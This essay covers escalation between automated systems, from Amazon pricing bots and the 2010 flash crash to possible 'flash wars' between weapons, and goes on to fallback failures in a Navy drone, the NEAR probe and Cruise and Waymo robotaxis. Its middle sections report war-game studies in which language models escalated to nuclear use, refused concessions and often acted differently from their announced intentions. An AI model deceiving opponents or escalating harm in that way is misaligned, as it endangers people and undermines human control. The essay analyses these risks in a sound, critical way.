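In the spring of 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54, but the only two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95 (Nanopolitan, *Internet Meme of the Day*, 2011). Eisen watched the prices for several days and worked out the rules behind them (quoted in The Register, 2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours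 later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

Both rules made commercial sense. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* explains that profnath wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one before it could deliver, so it needed a price well above the competition. Either rule works well against a rival whose price stays put. Together they multiplied the price each day by

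$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

At this rate, a price of $2.2 million grows to $23.7 million in ten days. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011). Starting from $100, the two programs would have needed a little over seven weeks to reach that price.

Somebody then noticed the prices. AskWoody, a computing newsletter, reports that profnath's price dropped to $106.23 the next day and that bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. Lowering a price does not change the rules that set it, so if both programs had carried on as before, the prices would have passed a million dollars again in less than six weeks.

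### When a reaction grows

The same arithmetic applies to any two machines that answer each other. Suppose machine A responds to an act of a given size with one *k<sub>A</sub>* times as large, and machine B responds with one *k<sub>B</sub>* times as large. If the first act has size *x*<sub>0</sub>, then after *n* full exchanges the size is

$$x_n = x_0\,(k_A k_B)^n$$

The exchange escalates if the product of the two response factors is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less than 1, so neither factor alone determines the outcome. An inspector who examined only profnath's program, which always undercut its rival, would have had no reason to expect a price of 23 million dollars.

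| A's response factor | B's response factor | Product | Size after ten exchanges, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 | 1.2706 | 1.27 | 10.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 0.9, but overestimates B by 20% | 0.9, but overestimates A by 20% | 1.17 | 4.7 |

The last row matters most for weapons. Both machines are programmed to respond with less force than they receive, but the exchange still escalates because each sensor overestimates the force the other side used. Two armies could therefore end up fighting even if they had inspected each other's code and found it restrained.

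The formula gives the number of exchanges but not how long they take. Ten exchanges took the booksellers ten days, but would take at most 20 seconds between two guns that each respond within a second.

### The stock-market crash of May 6, 2010

Financial markets have already shown what happens when many fast programs react to one another. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main US stock indexes, already more than 4% below the previous day's close, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) is the official inquiry by staff of the two US agencies that regulate futures and shares.

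At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

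Meanwhile, the number of willing buyers shrank. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Orders to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had fallen to a quarter of their morning level. According to the inquiry, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in the last 14 seconds of the fall but added only about 200 to their own holdings.

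At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised and then began to rise, as Drum (2010) notes in a commentary on the inquiry. The regulators' presentation (SEC and CFTC, 2010) dates the rebound from this pause.

A recovery can follow a pause without being caused by it. But the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising, and sold more than half of its contracts after the low point. The market therefore both collapsed and recovered while the same program was selling under the same rule. The other traders' response had changed, and the pause had given them time to return with offers to buy.

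The inquiry found no manipulation behind the plunge, but in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake sell orders that they said had contributed to it. If they were right, he was deliberately feeding false signals to other traders' programs, and an enemy could try to deceive a sentry gun in the same way.

The pause also covered only one market. Many individual shares went on falling, some to a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled trades at the most absurd prices. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a wider safeguard that regulators then approved, which halts trading in a share across the United States for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes. An advisory committee judged that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short during major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent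 another Flash Crash*.

### Whether weapons could have a "flash war"

Some military analysts fear that automated weapons could behave similarly. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports concern about "flash wars", in which the speed of autonomous weapons causes escalation that nobody intended. CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, notes that Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and Americans write of "hyperwar", both meaning fighting too fast for people to control. CNAS adds that commanders might lose control over escalation and find it harder to end a war.

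If automated patrol boats operate on both sides of a disputed line at sea, a harmless turn could lead to an exchange of fire. One boat might turn sharply to avoid a fishing net, and the other's software might classify the turn as an attack run and aim its gun at the boat. If the first boat is programmed to fire a warning shot when a gun is aimed at it, and the second to fire back when shot at, both would be following rules their navies had approved, and their officers would learn about the net only afterwards.

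The Chicago exchange could stop every trader at once because they all traded on its computers. Rival navies have no shared authority that could stop both sides' boats. Each navy could switch off its own, but the first to do so would leave them exposed to the other's. Navies also can't undo a sinking the way an exchange can cancel trades the next morning.

Two autonomous weapons can escalate only until one runs out of ammunition, whereas prices have no such limit. Suppose two border guns carry 500 rounds each and answer every burst, two seconds later, with twice as many shots. If one gun fires a single shot by accident, the tenth burst empties one of them 18 seconds later, by which time the pair have fired about 840 rounds. The limit ends the exchange between the guns, but probably too late for anyone standing between them, and the human commanders on both sides can still continue the fight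 with other weapons.

An army can choose its guns' response factor, the number of shots they fire for each shot they receive. If both sides use a factor of one half, an accidental burst of 100 shots leads to fewer than 200 in total, including the first burst. One army can keep the exchange from growing on its own if it knows roughly how the other's guns respond. If the other side fires two shots for each one it receives, any factor below one half is enough.

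But guns are rarely deployed alone. Suppose ten guns line each bank of a river, and each fires an average of 0.3 shots for every shot it detects. One shot then draws three from the opposite bank, and those three draw nine in return. Each gun fires far fewer shots than it detects, but the total fire still grows ninefold with each exchange. To prevent this, designers must limit the response of the whole line, which requires the guns to share a count of the shots they have already fired.

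Weapons also differ from prices in that the first response can do serious harm. A price rises through thousands of values before it becomes absurd, but a gun's first shot may kill somebody, and the deaths of a patrol can bring two armies into conflict even if no machine fires again. In such cases the danger is a wrong first shot, so the error probability discussed earlier is more useful for judging the risk than the product of the response factors.

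The argument therefore shows that a flash war is possible, but it gives little indication of how likely one is, because that depends on response rules that armies keep secret.

### A war game with automated forces

Researchers have no real cases to examine, so they have turned to war games. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describe a game in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably understand human signals worse than people do, especially signals of de-escalation.

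To show resolve, the players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. This resembles a threat that works by giving up control, because an opponent has reason to keep away from guns that fire by themselves. But the opponent has to know about the setting, and it cannot see a software change across a border any more than it can see the Korean guns' automatic mode. A player who raises the setting as a warning may therefore increase the risk of accidental fire without the opponent noticing the change.

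RAND calls the work exploratory. One game can reveal a path to escalation that planners had overlooked, but it can't show how often forces would take it. The people who designed and ran the game determined how the imagined machines behaved.

### Language models as national leaders

Later studies replaced the human players with language models. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let models run eight invented nations for 14 turns. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) notes that their models included early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, now several generations old. Most models escalated, some entered arms races, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the escalation as sudden and without a reliable pattern.

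In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against each other in a longer game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Each player led a nuclear-armed state. On every turn, each player announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities.

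At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon (one aimed at military targets) in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No player chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included mere signals, and after a smaller share of actual nuclear uses (Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% in another).

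The outcome depended on which models played each other. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. This fits the feedback condition, under which testing one machine can't show what two will do together.

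Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour even more. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of the eight with deadlines. One reason may be that nobody can retaliate after the last turn, so restraint no longer brings any benefit. But the deadline games had more alarming scenarios. In one, the players were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

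### How much the rules of Payne's game explain

The game rewarded escalation directly. On each turn, the player that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A player that matched its opponent gained nothing, and one that responded below parity lost ground, so the rules rewarded a response factor greater than 1. Threats to destroy cities also counted for much less until either player had used a tactical nuclear weapon, which made the first use of one more valuable. The players saw descriptions of the actions without numbers, so it is unclear how much of this they worked out, but they could see the territory change after every turn.

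A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to another rule. Whenever a player chose an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. These accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the three full-scale nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those cases and a set of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

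One-sided accidents are a reasonable way to study whether players can recover from a mistake, but they are poorly suited to measuring how aggressive the players are, and Payne's totals don't separate recovery from aggression. The accident rule may still be the most realistic part of the game for a perimeter machine, since a weapon that fires by mistake always escalates.

The 95% figure also sounds more extreme than the behaviour behind it, because it depends on the length of the games as well as on how inclined the players were to use nuclear weapons. Each game contained about 31 actions, counting both players. If 9% of actions were nuclear strikes, and they occurred independently, about 95% of games would contain at least one. According to the LessWrong post, no model chose actions at or above tactical nuclear use in more than 11% of its moves, even with the accidents included.

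*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that such games provide data about language models but very little about human crises. It also suggests that the models escalate because of the texts they were trained on. Public writing on nuclear strategy concentrates on threats and resolve, governments overstate in public how willing they are to use their weapons, and few authors have written about how to accept defeat. These texts therefore contain many more arguments for standing firm than for giving way. This explanation is plausible, but GPT-5.2 kept a long peace when it played against itself, so whatever it learned from such texts doesn't always lead to escalation.

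### Later tests without a live opponent

Nobody has published an exact replication of Payne's tournament. The largest later test, by Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the company Scale AI, had no opponent and no score. They gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variants, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini had the highest rate of recommending nuclear use, at 1.9%, but was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

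These rates are far lower than a reader would expect from Payne's headline figures. The lack of an opponent and a score is probably part of the reason, but the models and the wording also differed. The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, so an officer who asks once learns little about what the model would recommend the next time.

Other experiments changed only the framing. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the instructions primed them with coercion, and an emphasis on norms strongly reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) used a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons and launching was always the winning move. Some models recommended launching far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.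 League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game about a border dispute in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* and concluded that they don't know what causes the escalation.

### From a simulated president to a sentry gun

A close-in gun or a sentry with a fixed target profile doesn't plan ahead, so a story about declining empires or a looming deadline has no effect on it. An engineer can look up its response factor in its code. Payne's percentages therefore don't show how often such a machine would fire.

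The structure of the game carries over better. Two guards on a border also act without seeing each other's next move, and neither can tell a rival's malfunction from an attack. If their designers measure success by ground held, as the game did, a machine that plans or learns will tend to avoid any response weaker than its rival's action, because that response would count as failure. The hawk-dove game led to the same conclusion for a different reason, since fighting spreads when losing ground is worse than getting hurt.

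The results apply more directly where a language model commands weapons, for instance by setting the alert level for a fleet of patrol boats. The model's response factor isn't written down, and the studies above suggest that it varies with the wording of the report, the language and the run. Engineers would have to measure it with a live opponent, and again whenever either side changed its model.

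### Designs that damp escalation

A delay before each response is the simplest measure. It doesn't change the product of the response factors, so the exchange still grows, but more slowly. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to understand an incident and step in, and every exchange adds 10% to the fire. If an exchange takes two seconds, 300 of them fit into those ten minutes, and the guns will be empty long before the officer acts. If an exchange takes a minute, ten fit, and the fire grows by a factor of 2.6. One side can impose the delay alone if the other machine only reacts, because that machine has nothing to react to during the delay.

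Delaying a response makes a system more vulnerable to a real attack. A gun facing an incoming missile can't wait a minute, but a sentry system watching a distant man on foot can, and so can a patrol boat whose rival has only turned or aimed. Designers can therefore reserve instant fire for objects that are about to hit something and delay every other response.

Caps work whether or not an officer is watching. A proportional cap keeps each response below what the machine received, with a margin for error. If sensors on both sides may exaggerate by 20% and the rival observes the same cap, the response factor has to stay below about 0.83. An absolute cap works even if the rival has no cap. If bordeebook's program had refused to charge more than $500 for any book, profnath's behaviour would not have mattered. An equivalent rule for a border gun would let it respond with lights, a siren and a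 few warning shots, and require a person's approval for anything more.

A rival that knows about a cap may exploit it. In Payne's open-ended games, the other models learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and they took its territory. This is a serious objection to a cap that binds an entire army, but a weaker one to a cap on what the machines may do alone, because an intruder who continues past the warning shots then faces a commander who can use every other weapon.

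A machine can also calm an exchange by signalling what it is about to do, if the other side's sensors can read the signal. The 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea banned simulated attacks, including aiming guns at the other side's ships, and provided for signals to announce manoeuvres. Rival machines would need similar signals in a fixed format, such as a radio code for "that shot was a malfunction" or a pattern of lights for "withdrawing".

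Such a code is useful only if the receiver can rely on it. In Payne's games, players' actions matched their announced intentions about 72% of the time for Claude, 75% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Gemini. When Claude took nuclear-level action, it usually went further than it had announced. A machine that acts on a radio message alone would be easy to fool. Lowering a gun barrel to the ground is a more reliable signal, because the rival can check it by camera and raising the gun again takes a few seconds.

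## What a machine does when it loses contact or cannot go on

The measures against escalation depend on working machines that an officer can still reach. But radio links fail and sensors break, so designers have to decide beforehand what a machine will do when that happens, which is called its fallback behaviour. This matters most on a remote machine, because by the time the fallback starts, the people who could correct a mistake are often out of reach.

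### Six possible responses

A machine in trouble can do one of six things, and each of them is dangerous somewhere.

| Fallback | Where it works | Where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A slow robot in an empty field | A car on a railway crossing |
| Hold position and wait | A space probe with its solar panels towards the Sun | A hovering drone that runs out of fuel over a town |
| Return to base | A survey drone with a clear route home | A drone whose route home crosses an airport |
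| Continue the task | A probe on a long, uneventful flight | A weapon whose target area has since filled with civilians |
| Disable itself | A mine that has broken loose | A drone that drops onto a street |
| Escalate | A burglar alarm that sounds when someone cuts its wire | A gun that fires without approval when someone cuts its cable |

An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, because it has to keep moving to stay in the air. Stopping is usually safest for a car, but only if the car can still work out where it is. The right fallback therefore often depends on information the machine may just have lost.

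Designers usually arrange several fallbacks in order of severity. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, used a five-step scale, which it included in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). A car with a trivial fault finished its shift, while one with a more serious fault completed its trip under stricter driving limits and returned to the depot. At the third step the car pulled over, and at the fourth it slowed gradually while avoiding junctions. At the fifth, a car that had completely lost its main driving functions stopped quickly in its lane. The scale is sensible because a car with less ability attempts less, but the worst faults leave it standing in traffic.

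### How a machine detects trouble

The simplest trigger is a timer. Many computers have a watchdog, a countdown on a separate circuit that the main program has to keep resetting. If the program freezes, the countdown reaches zero and the circuit restarts the computer. Many spacecraft also count the time since the last command from Earth. If several days pass without one, the software treats the receiver as broken and switches to the spare.

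To detect a lost link, designers often use a heartbeat, a short message that the control station sends at fixed intervals. The machine starts its fallback after missing a set number in a row. Suppose a station sends one message a second and one in ten gets lost at random. A drone that reacts to three missed messages in a row will start its fallback by mistake about every 18 minutes. If it waits for six, this happens only about every 13 days, but the drone spends three more seconds without control when the link is really lost. In practice, losses cluster because an obstacle such as a hill can block many messages in a row, so mistaken fallbacks are more common than calculated here.

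A fault monitor compares a measurement, such as temperature or acceleration, with a limit. A tighter limit catches more real faults but raises more false alarms, as with the classifier's score for threats.

Low confidence can also trigger a fallback. If the software's confidence score for its best interpretation of a scene is too low, the machine slows down or asks a person. A wrong interpretation with a high score does not trigger the fallback, so the machine carries on.

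None of these triggers identifies the cause by itself. A missing heartbeat may mean that the operator's transmitter failed, the drone's antenna broke, an enemy is jamming the signal, or the drone flew behind a hill. Returning to base might be right in one of these cases and wrong in another.

### The helicopter that flew towards Washington

On August 2, 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that weighs up to 3,150 pounds, at the Patuxent River air station in Maryland. FlightGlobal reports that the operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman as saying that a program should then have brought it straight back to the airfield to land.

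The helicopter instead flew 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. It was about 40 miles from Washington, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The military nearly sent fighters to intercept it, IEEE Spectrum reported, and the operators regained control after about 30 minutes by switching to another ground control station.

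The Navy blamed a software anomaly that let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedure, and it restricted further flights. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an unfortunate action by a user contributed. These statements leave the mechanism unclear, including why the helicopter took that particular course.

IEEE Spectrum reports that the Navy also blamed a "software issue" for the loss of control itself. If a single fault both cut the link and disabled the automatic return, the return gave no protection against that fault. Suppose the link fails on one flight in 100 and the automatic return fails one time in 100. A drone would go astray once in 10,000 flights if the two failures were independent, but it could go astray once in 100 if one bug caused both. The second ground station was useful because it could work when the first did not.

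### The probe that spent its fuel recovering

Unlike the Fire Scout, which did not carry out its fallback, the NEAR spacecraft started its own, but in response to a false alarm, and the recovery did far more harm than the original problem. On December 20, 1998, NEAR was to fire its main engine for 15 minutes to catch up with the asteroid Eros. A radio signal took almost 21 minutes to travel one way, so the spacecraft had to handle any problem alone.

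The NEAR spacecraft's engine shut down within a fraction of a second of igniting. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), the official review board's report, traced the shutdown to a fault monitor. The software was set to stop the engine if sideways acceleration exceeded 0.10 metres per second squared, a sign of uncontrolled thrust. The normal jolt of ignition probably exceeded 0.15 metres per second squared. A similar jolt had appeared in the data from the engine's only previous firing, in July 1997, but nobody had understood what it meant.

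Shutting down was safe in itself, because the mission team had planned for a missed burn. But the script of commands that followed an abort lacked the instruction to switch from steering with thrusters to steering with reaction wheels, which spin to turn the spacecraft without using fuel. The thrusters set the spacecraft rotating towards the Sun, the wheels could not slow it in time, and it turned too far. Contact with Earth ended 37 seconds after the engine was due to start and did not resume for 27 hours.

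The fallback routine then tried to remove the excess rotation by firing the thrusters, in what is called a momentum dump. A separate rule interrupted any dump that lasted longer than 300 seconds and handed control to a backup computer, in case the first one was faulty. The rule allowed only five such switches, and after that it no longer interrupted dumps. One later dump lasted more than 1,000 seconds, and the spacecraft probably used most of the lost fuel in this period. Altogether it made 15 dumps and used 29 kilograms of fuel.

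The designers had limited how many times the spacecraft could switch between computers because endless switching could have kept either computer from recovering the spacecraft. But when that limit took effect, it removed the only limit on how long the thrusters could fire. Testing each rule separately would not have revealed this problem.

Hoffman and colleagues never fully explained what happened. They ran 128 simulations on copies of the flight computers and reproduced roughly the first 47 minutes. After that, the simulated spacecraft recovered quickly, unlike the real one. The closest match assumed very noisy readings from the gyros, the sensors that measure rotation, so that the spacecraft kept correcting a motion it was measuring badly. But in those simulations it never settled unless the noise fell, whereas the real NEAR eventually settled. The low battery voltage had also switched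 off the data recorder and erased the detailed record.

The fallback still kept the battery from draining completely, and when contact resumed, the spacecraft was stable, with its panels facing the Sun and its battery full. The team fired the engine successfully two weeks later, and NEAR reached Eros in February 2000, 13 months late. It had enough fuel left for the original mission, but almost none to spare.

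A cap on the total fuel for a recovery would have prevented most of the waste. But if the later dumps finally steadied the spacecraft, the cap might also have left it tumbling with its battery running down. The board couldn't explain the recovery, so nobody knows whether those dumps were needed.

Hoffman and colleagues blame the missing command on insufficient review and testing of the script. Engineers had moved some older scripts into a new software tool by hand, and the engineer responsible for the whole spacecraft did not take part in the final review. Such errors are easy to miss in emergency routines, because people have few chances to notice them in a routine that runs once in a mission.

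### The robotaxi that pulled over with a woman underneath

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but struck her at 18.6 miles an hour and ran over her. It stopped within two seconds. Roughly a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

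Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, reconstructed the car's decision in the report that Cruise filed. After a frontal collision with a person, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there. After a side collision, which the software rated as less severe, it was supposed to stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic. The software chose the second response because it had calculated that the woman was beside the car.

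The software got the pedestrian's position wrong because it had lost track of her. Just before the impact, she was so close to the car that its body hid her from most of the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. Only her raised leg was in view, and it extended towards the next lane. The software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so it did not have to classify her as a pedestrian to respond correctly, but it did need her position.

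A mislabelled lane edge in the car's map made matters worse. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but because of this second mistake the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place.

The car finally stopped because the trapped woman's body was resisting its movement, which made its wheels turn at different speeds. The software registered this as a mechanical problem, not as a trapped person. Without that response, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). Koopman also notes that a camera on the car's left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

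Exponent found no hardware or software fault that had contributed to the crash. By the definition of failure in the first section, the fallback arguably worked as designed, but the design relied on a wrong picture of the world. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

The industry calls the state the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that this term overstates the safety involved. The standard that defines it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and moving to a different stopping place can itself be dangerous.

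Pulling over does have a purpose, since another vehicle may hit a car that stays in its lane. Suppose that staying there leads to a serious injury one time in 10,000 before help arrives. Assuming the possible injuries are about equally bad, pulling over is safer only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below one in 10,000. A car that has just hit something and lost track of it can't be nearly that certain that nobody is underneath.

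Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from the remote assistance staff before it moved again. The staff, hundreds of miles away in Arizona, connected to its video and audio within about five seconds of the impact, but the car's fallback was already pulling it over. If the car had waited ten seconds, a person could have looked at the video before it moved.

### The robotaxis that waited together

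Two years later, robotaxis in the same city caused trouble by not moving. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out its traffic lights. Cars belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars had a rule to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the blackout caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

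A fleet can stall even when its cars handle most junctions by themselves. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, five remote employees can each answer 60 requests for help an hour, or 300 in total. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every ten hours, so the staff receive 100 requests an hour. In a blackout, each moving car meets ten dark traffic signals an hour and asks for help at one of them. If every car kept moving, the staff would receive 1,000 requests an hour.

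The queue then grows until about 700 cars are stopped and the 300 still moving send requests no faster than the staff can answer them. Each stopped car waits about two hours and 20 minutes.

| Change | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 400 | 40 minutes |
| Cars ask at one signal in 50 instead of one in 10 | Only a few | Minutes at most |

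The cars in this example cross nine out of ten dark signals without help, yet 70% of the fleet still gets stuck, even though the model leaves out traffic jams. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could require moving another first. That is difficult if the software and remote staff handle each car separately.

Stopped cars can hurt people by delaying emergency services. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The company paused its service at 6 p.m. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, says that a robotaxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.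 It also reports that cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, and that people had to move about 60 cars by hand. These second-hand figures can't be compared directly with the 7,000 crossings, because a car that waited three minutes and then crossed may appear in both counts.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (*Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, 2026).

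Extra staff would not help if the cars couldn't reach them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also disabled mobile networks, and that an earthquake, flood or fire could stop hundreds of robotaxis at once. A fallback that relies on human help is therefore weakest in a disaster, when many cars need it and the network may be down. A better fallback would let a car clear the junction by itself and wait at the kerb, provided it can detect that nobody is in the way, which Cruise's car failed to do.

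Both companies' fallbacks would have looked reasonable in an ordinary test with one car. To reveal the problem, a test of Cruise's fallback would have had to include a person in a place the sensors couldn't cover, and a test of Waymo's would have had to include hundreds of cars and a shortage of staff. Similar conditions are not unusual for weapons, because smoke and damage give machines a wrong picture of their surroundings, and a single jammer can trigger the same fallback in every drone within its range.

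### Mines that have to become harmless

Governments first regulated the fallback behaviour of weapons more than a century ago. Both navies laid sea mines during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and some drifted away and kept sinking merchant and fishing boats after the war ended. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 therefore banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes had to become harmless once they missed their target.

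Under these rules, a mine must become harmless once control over it is lost. A simple mechanism can do this, such as a plug that dissolves in seawater and lets the mine sink. The rules don't require a mine to distinguish a warship from a fishing boat, which no mine of the time could do.

The 1996 version of the mines protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons added reliability limits for some mines, including anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, and the two mechanisms together must leave no more than one mine in 1,000 working after 120 days.

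If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may survive the first month, and up to 10 may still be able to kill after four months. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit, the backup must fail in no more than one of every 100 surviving mines. The backup is usually a battery that runs down, after which the mine can't detonate as designed. This is particularly robust because the battery runs down by itself, while the self-destruct charge needs a working timer and detonator.

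A minefield that meets these design standards is still not safe. Thirty days is a long time for a farmer who needs to reach his field, and villagers can't tell which ten mines are left. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 banned anti-personnel mines altogether for the states that joined it, which do not include the United States or Russia.

### Weapons that lose their link

A drone has more options than a mine when it loses contact. The first version of the American directive on autonomous weapons, from 2012, said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and attack new targets after communications degrade or fail. The weapon could still attack a target that an authorised operator had already selected.

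The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive replaced that version and has a more general rule in place of the sentence. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match its operators' intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. When the link is down it can't get that input, so it must end the engagement. A weapon that loses the link while still within its time and area may go on selecting targets if its approved design allows it, because the rule does not make losing the link itself a reason to stop.

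Removing the sentence changes less in practice than it might seem to. Neither version bans outright a drone that begins to choose its own targets when jammed. Under the old text, such a drone fell outside the routine approval process, and senior officials had to review it. Under the new text, it has an autonomous mode and usually needs senior approval before development and again before use.

The military argument against a strict rule is that jamming is cheap and common, and a drone that abandons its mission whenever it loses contact is useless against an enemy with a jammer. If jammers cut the link on seven flights out of ten, an army whose drones turn back needs more than three times as many flights to get the same number through. Under the directive, minimising failures does not mean reducing risk "by never engaging targets".

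This is a good argument for letting a drone finish an attack that a person has already approved, as the steering software described earlier does in the last seconds of flight. It is a much weaker argument for letting the drone pick a new target. The drone over Zaporizhzhia had no radio link after launch, so its operators accepted from the start that nobody could call it back. But if a drone changes from supervised to unsupervised targeting when its link fails, the enemy can trigger that change by jamming the link. A soldier who did so to protect his unit would also remove the only person who could stop the drone from hitting a school behind the unit.

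An enemy can also exploit a gentler fallback, such as returning to base. In December 2011, Iran displayed an almost intact American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's control link, which put it on autopilot, and had then sent false navigation signals so that it landed in Iran instead of at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction.

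A jammed drone could be programmed for a compromise between aborting its mission and choosing its own targets. It could continue only to a target that an operator had already picked, attack only radars or other objects that civilians don't resemble, or fly to an empty area and disarm. Each option reduces the drone's military value somewhat, but leaves the decision about whom to attack with a person who made it while the link still worked.

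### Silence as a trigger for attack

Designers of a border gun have to decide what it does when it loses contact. If it stops firing, an attacker will cut its cable, but if it switches to automatic fire, it may shoot the technician who comes to repair the cable. To choose, they have to judge what probably caused the loss of contact.

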